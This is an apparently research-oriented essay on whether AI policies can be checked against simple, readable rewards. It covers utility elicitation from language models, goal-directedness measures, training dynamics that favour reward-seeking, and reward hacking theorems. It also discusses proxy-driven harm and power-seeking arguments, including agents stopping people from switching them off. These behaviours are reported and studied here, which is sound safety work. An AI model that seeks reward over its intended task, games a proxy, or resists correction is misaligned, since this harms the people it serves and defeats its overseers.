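This class is small in the sense that it uses only 1,000 numbers to explain choices between 124,750 possible pairs. But every outcome gets its own numbers, so the fitted utilities don't show how the model would value an outcome that isn't on the list. Nobody knows a language model's true values, so the utilities could only be checked against more of its choices.

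Larger models made more consistent choices. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1%. The utilities also predicted held-out choices better for larger models, and Mazeika and colleagues could estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity.

For some outcomes they used a more readable class of utility functions. They modelled the utility of N units of a good, such as N lives saved in a given country, as a ln N + b, which has two parameters per good, and left out goods that the curve fitted badly. From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They noted that the same model might deny this preference if asked directly.

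### Does the wording matter?

When a choice is close, even strong models sometimes answer "A" whichever outcome comes first. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and average the answers, which turns this habit into a 50–50 preference. They argue that the habit is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. The utilities predicted held-out choices better after averaging, which is reasonable evidence for this view. But the utilities describe the averaged answers, so they may not match the answer a model gives when asked once.

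They also varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels of the questions, and put some questions after long software logs. The utilities hardly changed, but these checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and every version of the questions still asked for a choice between two options.

Changing the type of question made more difference. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so only 37% of the time. With many paintings to choose from, the largest models' result is far better than guessing, but the fitted utilities don't explain more than a third of their answers.

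A test with money gives more reason for caution. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied assistants that read a person's description of what they like and ask a language model to turn it into dollar values. Suppose the model estimates that you would pay at most $400 for flight A and $300 for flight B, and both cost $250. Then B would have to be $100 cheaper for you to like the two deals equally. If the model answers $40 when asked directly for that discount, no single set of values explains all three answers.

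Ford and colleagues looked for a separate dollar value for each item that would bring them closest to matching all the answers, assuming only that paying a dollar more makes an offer worth a dollar less. They also compared direct answers about two offers with the sum of answers along a chain of offers linking them. Across six models and examples with flights, flats and hotels, they found large inconsistencies that repeating the questions didn't remove, particularly between questions about one item and questions about two.

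These models were judging for someone else, so the result doesn't show that their own preferences are inconsistent. But it does show that counting cycles can miss an inconsistency. The answers of $100 and $40 both put flight A first, and counting cycles checks only the order. Claims such as "ten American lives for one Japanese life" also depend on the sizes of utilities, so the sizes need testing too.

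### Preferences that don't motivate

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the choice experiment with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes involved countries, religions, animals and political policies. The original finding held up well. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, and at least 89% for every model and type of outcome.

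They then tested whether the models would work harder for the outcomes they preferred. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. A prompt might promise that a sponsor would fund one of the model's favourite or least favourite outcomes if its essay won a competition. Three other language models compared the results without knowing which promise had been made for each. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice.

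| Change to the prompt | How often the changed prompt led to better work |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better essays when the prompt urged them to and worse ones when winning would fund something harmful. But their own preferences made no detectable difference to quality over 8,400 comparisons, even when the gap in utility was very large. Letting the models reason before writing didn't change this.

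Most developers would welcome a model that works equally hard whatever the prize. But someone who had seen only the 94% figure might have concluded that these models pursue the outcomes they rank highly, and would have predicted their essays wrongly. Other behaviour may follow the utilities more closely. Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and some of their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A developer who applies the simple-reward requirement to a language model should therefore test the reward on the kinds of work the model will do.

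### Compressing preferences into principles

A short list of written principles is probably the most readable reward class anyone has tried for language models. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts from people's or models' preferences between answers. A language model proposes principles that could explain these preferences, such as "prefer the more concise answer". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests them on the data and discards the ones that do badly. It aims for a list of limited length from which a language model can reconstruct as many of the original preferences as possible.

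In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested this on three collections of comparisons that developers use to train or evaluate language models. They knew the true labels, but not the reasons behind them. Using up to 30 principles, a language model reconstructed 64.5% of new labels, compared with 50% for guessing. The other 35.5% stayed unexplained, though some of these may be inconsistent choices that no list of principles could explain.

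A list of principles also doesn't settle conflicts between them. If one answer is more accurate and the other is shorter, a weighted sum of features gives a definite result, but a list leaves the decision to whoever applies it. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that read the whole list with a majority vote in which each principle that applied to a pair counted once. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs, and the vote reconstructed 60.7% of the labels, fewer than the language model did. Some of the language model's success therefore came from its own unstated judgement.

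They improved the lists by discarding weak principles early and rewriting borderline ones, using examples where those principles had failed. The majority vote then reconstructed 64.6% of labels, compared with the language model's 65.5%, so a rule that anyone can follow was almost as accurate. Small decision trees did slightly worse, partly because counting votes requires a large tree. Clifford and colleagues proved that a tree needs at least 16,384 leaves to reproduce a majority vote among 29 principles exactly.

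Even with a majority vote, a language model has so far had to decide which answer each principle favours. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they picked the same answer only about 73% of the time. A single model asked twice picked the same answer about 81% of the time. Two overseers could therefore approve the same list of principles and still expect different behaviour from a model that follows it.

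## Does requiring a simple reward make a policy more goal-directed?

Retraining a policy until it meets the simple-reward requirement seems likely to make it more goal-directed, which is a problem if goal-directed systems are the dangerous ones. The size of the effect depends on how goal-directedness is defined, and researchers have proposed several measures.

### A score for goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in crediting a system with goals when this helps us predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better you can predict a policy's actions by assuming it pursues a certain reward than by guessing at random.

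For a policy π and a reward R, the score is

MEG(π, R) = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n))].

The sum runs over the policy's decisions, n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over what happens when π acts. π_β is the maximum causal entropy version of the soft-optimal policy for R. The formula uses the β for which π_β best predicts π's actions, because an agent can have a goal and still pursue it imperfectly.

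In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting soft-optimal policy does the same, so the average log-probability it assigns to the mouse's choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Predicting each direction with probability 0.5 gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

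You can also read the score as evidence. Each choice by the perfect mouse doubles the odds that it is after the cheese rather than moving at random, because e^0.69 is about 2. For the 80% mouse, the odds typically grow by a factor of about 1.2 per choice.

Doubling the reward doesn't change the score, since halving β gives the same predictions. The score is always zero for a reward that the agent can't affect. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it, because β can be negative and its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a policy a negative score instead.

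If you don't know which reward to test, you can use the highest score for any reward in a class.

### Passing the test guarantees a minimum score

Suppose the developer uses the same soft planner and accepts a policy if some reward in the class predicts its actions with an average log-loss of at most L. (Log-loss is minus the log-probability, so lower is better.) For that reward, the score per decision is at least

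ln n − L.

The score for the whole class is a maximum over every reward in the class and every β, so it can't be lower than the score for any single reward and β. With two actions and L at 0.2, every accepted policy scores at least 0.69 − 0.2, or 0.49, per decision. To pass, the mouse would have to reach the cheese about 95% of the time. With four actions, every accepted policy scores at least 1.19 per decision.

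The reverse is nearly true. If a policy's goal-directedness is at least ln n − L, some reward in the class predicts it with a log-loss of at most L, although β may have to be negative, which the requirement doesn't allow. Except in that case, testing for a simple reward with a soft planner is the same as requiring a minimum level of goal-directedness towards the rewards in the class. The minimum falls to zero only when L reaches ln n, and then a policy that acts at random also passes.

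If the developer uses an exact planner instead, the tolerance is how far the policy's return may fall short of the optimum, and the floor on the score depends on how much each decision matters. For a given reward, the score depends only on the policy's expected return, because the best β is the one that gives the soft-optimal policy that same return. At the fork on the way to the airport, the short road is worth about 7 points more than the long one. With a tolerance of 2 points, your friend can take the long road up to 28% of the time, so the floor there is 0.10. With a tolerance of half a point, it is 0.44. If both roads were equally good, there would be no floor.

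In this sense, the requirement makes policies more goal-directed only if they would otherwise have fallen below the floor. A driver trained extensively on a readable reward will probably be well above it anyway. The floor also applies only to the kinds of situation in which the developer measured the log-loss, so passing doesn't show that a policy will keep pursuing the reward in unfamiliar situations, which was the original worry.

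### Experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, but the squares in between are a cliff. It loses 10 points for each step on the cliff, gains 10 for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for each step on any other square. Wind pushes the agent one square further up 30% of the time.

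In one experiment, the agent took a random action some of the time and the best action otherwise. Its score for the environment's own reward was 2.4 with 10% random actions and 0.2 with 50%. When the reward could be any function of the state that a small neural network could represent, the highest scores found were 26.1 and 2.9, respectively.

The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising, since the agent followed the best policy for the environment's reward 90% of the time. It probably arises because a soft-optimal policy often makes mistakes that lose few points and rarely makes ones that lose many, while this agent made mistakes regardless of how many points they lost. A few random steps beside a cliff lose many points. A soft-optimal policy that lost as many would have to act much more randomly overall, so it predicts the agent's moves badly. A developer who retrained this agent until it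 passed would have to remove the mistakes that lose many points, which would make the agent better at pursuing the reward.

In the other experiment, the agent behaved optimally, and the researchers made the task easier by adding goal squares.

| Number of goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Best score found for any reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
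| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly fell as the task got easier, because more policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The best score for any reward stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for just those squares explained its behaviour better than the actual reward did. The search guarantees only a lower bound on the best score, and in the first row it missed the best reward.

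Developers who try to keep goal-directedness low by choosing rewards that are easy to satisfy may still get a policy that pursues something narrower very consistently. They won't notice this if the narrower reward isn't in the class of rewards.

### What the score leaves out

If the class includes rewards for copying the policy's own actions, any deterministic policy can get the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it would not be very insightful to score a language model for goals about the text it writes. A score can also be misleadingly low if the agent has a goal that nobody thought to include in the class.

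Small differences between policies can also produce very different scores. Two drivers might be disposed to make the same choice at every junction except the first, where one turns towards the city and the other towards the coast. They then spend the rest of the day in different places. The measure averages over the places each driver visits, so one could score as strongly goal-directed and the other as hardly goal-directed at all.

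The calculation also requires running many policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues expect that it may be intractable for large problems. They suggest that examining a network's internal workings could eventually be a more reliable way to identify its goals than observing its behaviour.

### Goals as short descriptions

At 0.49 per decision, 100 decisions would favour a goal over random choice by a factor of about 10²¹. But random choice is a weak baseline. In the ten-cell corridor, an agent that always goes left gets close to the highest possible score for "reach cell 1", but so would a toy car that can only roll left.

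Another family of measures compares the goal with the shortest description of the behaviour. Log-loss is relevant here because it measures how much information it takes to record what the policy did. A record of 1,000 choices between two actions normally takes 1,000 bits. If a reward predicts them with a log-loss of 0.2 nats per choice, the record takes about 289 bits. The reward's five weights take perhaps 50 more, for a total of about 339. For the toy car, though, "always left" is an even shorter description, so the goal explains nothing extra.

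*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* defines an agent's telos as the gap between the complexity of its behaviour and the complexity of the simplest utility function that explains it. The copying reward doesn't increase this gap, because it contains the whole behaviour and so is no simpler. A utility of zero everywhere is simple, but it makes every behaviour optimal. The measure therefore adds to a utility function's complexity the bits needed to pick out the agent's behaviour from all the behaviours optimal for that function. For a utility of zero, that means specifying nearly the whole behaviour.

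A pocket calculator has almost no telos, because its only plausible goal, giving the right answer to each sum, is as complicated as its behaviour. An AI that keeps inventing new ways to get paperclips has a huge amount, because its behaviour is complicated and its goal is simple. The essay places humans in between.

The paperclip example has a problem, because "work out the plan that makes the most paperclips and follow it" is itself a short description of the AI's behaviour. Suppose that code to recognise checkmate takes 100 bytes, a program that trains a chess player takes 50,000 bytes, and the trained network takes a billion bytes. If we measure complexity only by program length, the player's complexity is about 50,000 bytes, because a program of about that length can train the network and then use it.

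One solution is to measure complexity by computing time as well as length. A policy then has goal-directedness of at least g if, for some reward and set of starting beliefs about the world, every policy that does as well is at least g bits more complex than the reward and beliefs together. Good chess needs either a long program or a long calculation, while the rule for checkmate is short and quick to apply. The copying reward again gives a score of about zero, because it is as complex as the policy.

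A third approach looks at how a description's length grows with the size of the environment. A table that lists an action for every square of a maze gets longer as the maze gets bigger, while "reach the exit" stays the same length. This helps distinguish goals from lists of instructions, but it isn't enough, because "always choose action A" is also short in every environment, and an agent that follows it does nothing to make sure it can keep choosing A. A natural response is that a goal should be about the world rather than the agent's own output.

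The simple-reward requirement limits only one side of the comparison, the length of the reward. By these measures, a policy that meets the requirement is strongly goal-directed only if its behaviour is also hard to describe or compute without the reward. The toy car meets the requirement but has hardly any goal. However, developers want the requirement mainly for networks whose policies are too complicated to read, and the gap would be large for those policies.

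The requirement may also exclude some of the least goal-directed systems. The telos essay argues that intelligence and telos are mostly independent, so people could build capable systems that process information without meaningfully wanting anything. No weighted sum of arrival, fuel and near misses would explain a calculator's behavior. The calculator would pass if "gives the correct answer" were a feature, but that feature would hide most of the complexity.

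### Do capable systems become goal-directed anyway?

The requirement would make less difference if capable AI systems tended to pursue goals without it. Coherence arguments are one reason to expect that they do. Suppose you prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny. Someone could trade you around the circle, take three pennies, and leave you with the fruit you started with. To be safe from such losses, you have to act as if you are maximising the expected value of some utility function. A very capable AI would presumably avoid them, so people have concluded that it would be goal-directed.

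Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the conclusion doesn't follow. As the copying reward shows, every policy maximises some utility function, even the policy of a robot that just twitches on the ground. You therefore can't predict anything about an AI's behaviour from the fact that it maximises one. To conclude that an AI will be goal-directed, you need a further reason to think that it cares about outcomes. Shah accepts that there may be such reasons, for example that people will want to build goal-directed systems, but these are facts about the world that don't follow from the theorems.

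Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agrees that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour. But she argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely, because whether an agent is coherent depends on what it wants as well as what it does.

She imagines an assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then saves $1 by limiting you to evenings. You now pay $6 for a membership worse than the one you had for $5. An outsider could explain this by supposing the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it really wants you to have a good membership and keep your money, it has a reason to change. Its developers and users also have reasons to change it, and it may lose out to more consistent assistants.

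Grace expects such changes to leave an agent's preferences close to what they were. If it values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. She also expects it to waste less effort working against itself, and so on average to push harder towards whatever it favours. She doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and the argument may not apply to a system without anything like preferences.

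Much of this disagreement disappears once a developer requires a simple reward. Shah argued that someone has to specify what the agent cares about, and the developer does this by choosing the reward class. He also expects a system that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to usually be goal-directed, because a function someone can write down has to be fairly simple. But a trained network may not contain such a function, even when a simple reward fits its behaviour.

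Testing and retraining is also a force of the kind Grace describes. After retraining, the driver whose choices didn't fit any single penalty for near misses would probably settle on one and lose the habit of taking the long road on Sundays. The driver would behave mostly as before, but more consistently.

Another way to make utility explanations informative is to assume that simple utility functions are more probable than complicated ones. This assumption doesn't rule out any behaviour, but it leads to different predictions than assuming that simple policies are more probable. When the builder adds doors to the corridor, for example, someone who expects simple policies will predict that the agent keeps following its old rule, while someone who expects simple rewards will predict that it uses the doors.

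Coherence arguments don't establish which assumption is better, and neither is always right. People often follow rules such as "don't lie", which are short as policies but awkward to express as preferences about outcomes. The requirement uses the second assumption as a filter, so it passes policies that pursue simple outcomes but may reject those that follow simple rules for their own sake.

### Can the developer choose a harmless kind of goal?

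A defender of the requirement could accept all of this and point out that the developer chooses the class of rewards. A driver who tries to brake smoothly for the next ten seconds seems much less worrying than one who tries to gain influence over the next ten years, even if both get the highest possible score. The theorems about when agents seek power also depend on what kinds of reward the agents have.

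It might be safest to use rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, with a discount factor of zero. The agent then has no reason to plan, because later rewards don't count. But if people can understand such a reward, they can also understand the policy, since the agent takes whichever action scores highest, as in the linear rule for mountain car. The developer is in effect simplifying the policy again, and can no longer use a complicated policy to pursue a simple aim.

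An agent that cares only about short-range outcomes, such as the state of the world tomorrow, seems like a good compromise. However, a theorem by MacDermott and colleagues shows why it is hard to check that an agent cares about nothing beyond them.

Suppose an agent can affect a distant target T only through some nearer variables S. The theorem is that its score for S, allowing any reward on S, is at least as high as its score for T. The proof turns each reward on T into a reward on S by giving each value s the average reward that follows from it:

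R_S(s) = Σ P(t | s) R_T(t),

where the sum runs over the possible values t of T. Every policy has the same expected return under both rewards, so the near reward predicts the agent's actions at least as well as the distant one. If your friend can affect whether you catch your flight only through when you reach the airport, driving aimed at the flight will look at least as much like driving aimed at an arrival time.

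MacDermott and colleagues consider this an advantage because you don't have to look far into the future to find evidence that an agent is goal-directed. But it also means a good fit to a short-range reward doesn't show that the agent's aims are short-range. The converted reward may be too complicated to fall within a small class, but a developer can't rely on that. To distinguish agents with long-range aims from those with short-range aims, the developer needs tests in which a long-range aim requires an immediate sacrifice that no reward in the class can explain.

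The reward class also doesn't determine which motives a network develops during training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several that reinforcement learning might favour, such as seeking reward over the whole training episode or seeking only the return from the current action. These are idealised cases with blurry boundaries. A developer who allows only short-range rewards still has to find out which motive training produced.

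### What does training favour?

A network trained on a readable reward could learn many separate habits that happen to earn it, or it could learn to seek reward directly. A reward-seeking network is more goal-directed, and it would probably keep seeking reward in situations where the habits no longer earned it. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking rose during one of OpenAI's training runs.

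*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy mathematical model to study when this should happen. The model divides an AI's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about how to get reward and those where it doesn't. The AI has a separate level of skill at each kind, which improves with practice. Training increases the share of attempts of the kind that earns more reward. What the AI learns in one environment partly carries over to similar ones.

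Suppose a model thinks about its grader in one attempt in 1,000, and these attempts succeed more often than the rest. Training will make them more common. Meanwhile, the model gets nearly all its practice from attempts where it doesn't think about the grader, so it gets better at those and the advantage shrinks. In a single environment, reward-seeking can still become the model's usual approach if its initial advantage is large enough, or if the model's skill at it grows so quickly that it soon catches up with the alternative.

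Training on more environments can favor reward-seeking. A trick for one puzzle may be useless in the next, but thinking about what the grader rewards can help in both, so progress at this in each environment adds to progress in the others. If reward-seeking has an advantage in skill on average, and carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do, it becomes more likely to dominate as training becomes more varied. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

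The essay acknowledges that its model depends on some unrealistic assumptions. For example, the model assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an AI do it while reasoning about reward, although in reality most of the skill would be shared. It also assumes that reward-seeking has no extra downside. One reader objected that if reward-seeking mostly borrows ordinary skills, training may not favour it. Another suggested that narrower motives might make the best strategies easier to find. The essay says that its details shouldn't be taken too seriously until someone has tested them on real AI models.

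More recent work has moved in that direction. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The paper also tests the framework on real training runs. Like the toy model, the framework predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

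The starting model also matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which reinforcement learning amplifies traits that a model already has. If this effect holds, training on the same readable reward could turn one starting model into a reward-seeker and another into a collection of habits.

These results create a dilemma for anyone who requires a simple reward. Varied environments help prevent mistakes like the CoinRun agent's and make the test stronger. But a general strategy of pursuing the reward should also do best when many environments share one reward. A readable reward may add to this advantage, because a reward that people can easily understand may also be easy for a model to work out. None of the models covers this case directly, so the size of the effect is unknown.

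### Looking for goals inside a language model

A high score shows that a goal predicts what a network does, but not whether the network represents that goal internally. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such representations in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model. They gave the model text maps of mazes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and prompted it to move to a goal one step at a time.

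The agent's moves were mostly good, but they were worse in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference. When the agent had to fetch a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. "Reach the goal" would therefore explain its behaviour well.

But its mistakes followed a pattern. When the researchers removed the door but left the now-useless key, 97% of the model's moves were still optimal, and 75% of the rest went towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A developer who tested only how well "reach the goal" fitted the model's moves would probably have accepted the model and missed its tendency to go towards keys.

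They then trained small networks to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The best of these identified up to 76% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their real positions on average. The networks were poor at finding walls. The model seems to keep a rough map of what matters for the task.

This map helps explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the map the researchers reconstructed. An agent can therefore look less goal-directed than it is if it pursues a goal consistently but is wrong about where things are. A test of the simple-reward requirement that uses the true map would count those moves as evidence against the reward.

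The model's activity also contained traces of a plan. Before the model had reasoned about the maze, a small network could use this activity to predict its first five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, but longer plans and the map became harder to read from the activity. Reasoning seems to shift what the model represents from the whole maze to the next step.

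Being able to read a map from a model's activity doesn't prove that the model uses the map. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer's activity at the points in the text where they had read the map had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced every layer's activity at once, and only at the words that described the maze or just before the answer.

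The goal in this study also came from a prompt, so the results don't show which goals training puts into a network. To find out whether the simple-reward requirement strengthens internal maps and plans, researchers would need to train matching networks with and without it, then compare their behaviour and internal activity in mazes not used in training.

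## Are policies that serve simple rewards more likely to do harm?

A network that pursues the readable reward people found for it can still do harm. A short reward leaves out most of what people care about, so the network has no reason to protect those things. A network that consistently pursues any goal may also gain from keeping control, for example by stopping people from switching it off.

### Leaving out one good is enough

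Suppose a town has a budget of 10 to split between roads and parks. If x goes to roads and y to parks, the residents' utility is ln x + ln y, so an even split gives 2 ln 5, or 3.22. The town hands the budget to an AI system whose reward counts only roads. If the system spends 9.99 on roads and 0.01 on parks, utility is −2.30. Each further tenfold cut to parks lowers utility by about another 2.3, so utility can fall without limit.

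At first the system may seem to help. If the town used to spend 2 on roads and 8 on parks, utility starts at 2.77 and rises until the split is even. It then falls, returning to 2.77 when roads get 8, and the town is worse off than before only when roads get more than that.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a general version of this problem. The world has L attributes that people care about, and more of each is always better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The agent's reward is a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps pushing it towards its highest possible value. They proved that utility eventually falls below any level you care to name if two conditions hold:

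- For every level of utility, the achievable states that are at least that good form a bounded set. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
- Some attribute that the reward leaves out can fall low enough.

Without these conditions, the loss may be small or zero. If the residents' utility were x + y, they would be equally happy with any split, even one that neglected the parks. If instead a law guaranteed the parks at least 1, the worst split would be 9 and 1, with a utility of 2.20, which is lower than 3.22 but not disastrous.

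The conditions are plausible for many goods, because people usually care more about something as it gets scarcer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, but reward only the first two because these are easier to measure. In their simulation, overall utility rose, levelled off and then dropped quickly. The same happened when rewarding any other pair of these attributes.

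In this model, leaving out one attribute is enough to cause unlimited loss. A reward short enough to read is certain to leave something out, but nobody expects a large reward model to cover everything either, so both have this problem. A longer list may still help in practice, because it can include the attributes that matter most, and the theorem doesn't establish how quickly utility falls.

### When two rewards never conflict

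*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* uses a stricter test, calling two rewards "hackable" if improving a policy by one could ever make it worse by the other. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and you value each clean room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, but you would prefer the two clean rooms. If its reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such conflict arises, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

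Even this simplification fails once policies can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing gets 0.5 on its own reward, while one that always cleans just the kitchen gets 0, but you would prefer the clean kitchen. The paper proves that in any finite Markov decision process, if all random policies are allowed, two rewards can avoid conflict only if one gives every policy the same return, as a constant reward does, or both rank all policies identically.

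The proof is easiest for policies that can flip a coin at the start and then stick to a plan. If the robot's reward and yours never conflict, one policy is best by both and another is worst by both. Suppose a third policy is 70% of the way from worst to best by the robot's reward, but only 40% of the way by yours. A robot that flips a weighted coin, following the best policy 55% of the time and the worst policy otherwise, is 55% of the way by both rewards. It is therefore worse than the third policy by the robot's reward but better by yours, so the rewards conflict. To avoid this, the two percentages must match for every policy, and then the rewards rank all policies in the same order.

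The theorem still applies when a developer rejects most policies, as the simple-reward requirement does. It covers the set of all policies whose return is within some tolerance of the best, and with an exact planner, those are exactly the policies that pass the test for a given reward. Unless the readable reward and people's real preferences agree completely on that set, some of the policies that pass will do better by the reward and worse for people than others that pass. For a finite list of policies, like the 11 in the corridor, there is always a reward that differs from people's real preferences but never conflicts with them.

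The definition is deliberately strict, though the paper acknowledges it may be too strict. It counts conflicts that do people almost no harm, and conflicts that training would never encounter, since an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. So the theorem shows that a simplified reward can nearly always conflict with what people want, and the example of the town's budget shows how such a conflict can become a disaster.

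### The taxi that never arrives

A readable reward can also include too much. Developers often reward steps towards a goal, because the steps are easy to name and rewarding them speeds up training. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this can go very badly even in an environment with just three states.

The three states are like stages in a taxi's working day. While the taxi waits at the rank, it has a 1% chance each minute of getting a passenger. With a passenger aboard, it loses 1 point a minute for fuel, and it can either go to the destination or drive in circles. Arrival earns 100 points, and then the taxi returns to the rank. The best possible average is about 0.97 points a minute, which the taxi earns by taking every passenger straight to the destination.

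Suppose a developer decides that carrying passengers is a good sign, and changes the reward for a minute with a passenger from −1 to 2. Driving in circles forever now earns 2 points a minute, while delivering passengers earns only 1, because each delivery leads to a wait of about 100 minutes. An agent that maximises the new reward will never let its passenger out. By the original reward it loses 1 point a minute, the worst possible result. Any reward above about 0.99 points a minute for carrying a passenger would have had the same effect, even though arrival is worth 100.

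Learned rewards can contain this mistake by accident. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they tend to prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but the standard method assumes that they judge only what happened in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the method learns how promising each state is instead of how good it is in itself. With the taxi's numbers, this leads to the worst possible policy whenever arrival is worth more than about 1.01 points.

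In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. In one real case, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In a more worrying hypothetical, an AI therapist treats people who wash their hands compulsively. It is rewarded partly for getting a patient to resist the urge for a minute, which is a sensible early exercise. Cured patients stop coming, so the therapist could get more reward by repeating the exercise forever than by curing them.

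The problem is worst when the agent can rarely reach its real goal but can stay in some promising state indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues proved their results only for the three-state example, though they expect similar failures in more complex environments. Potential shaping would let a developer reward progress more safely, because it takes points away when the agent leaves a promising state. But it would also add terms to the reward, making the goal harder for people to find.

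### Can people fix the reward in time?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model to let a person check the world at regular intervals and replace the reward or switch the agent off. The town could reward spending on roads until the split is even and then stop. With more attributes, the person should reward the ones for which extra resources currently add the most utility. Any small enough change that increases the reward then also increases utility. The person can continue until extra resources would add as much utility through the best attribute left out as through those in the reward.

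This guarantee assumes that the agent does not waste resources and that it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A wasteful agent might wreck the parks to gain a millimetre of road, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. If the agent can also keep everything outside its reward constant, people can steer it to the best possible state, but such an agent is hard to build when nobody has a full list of what matters.

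Readable rewards are easier to revise. Someone who reads that the reward counts only roads can ask about the parks, and "2 points for each minute with a passenger" should make a careful reader suspicious. Omissions are harder to notice than mistakes, though, because only someone who knows the task will look for a feature that isn't there.

Weak optimisation can also limit the loss. If the town's system stops when roads get 7, utility is 3.04, which is still better than the original 2.77. A developer could therefore stop training early, or use a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best few percent of policies instead of choosing the best one. But it is hard to know when to stop. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* describes experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed.

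The simple-reward requirement also works against weak optimisation, because retraining a half-hearted policy until it passes makes it pursue the reward harder.

### Two doors

People can't rely on revising an agent's reward if the agent will prevent the revision. Many researchers expect capable agents to do so because control is useful for nearly any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized this argument.

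Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to one room, where the agent will stay forever. The right door leads to a hall with three more rooms, and the agent can pick any of them to stay in. If its goal is to end up in one of the four rooms, chosen at random, the right door is the better choice three times out of four.

The same reasoning works for rewards that give any number to each room. If a reward makes the left door better, swapping the left room's number with that of one of the other rooms makes the right door better. So for any reward, at least as many ways of shuffling its numbers favour the right door as favour the left, and with three rooms to swap with, three times as many do.

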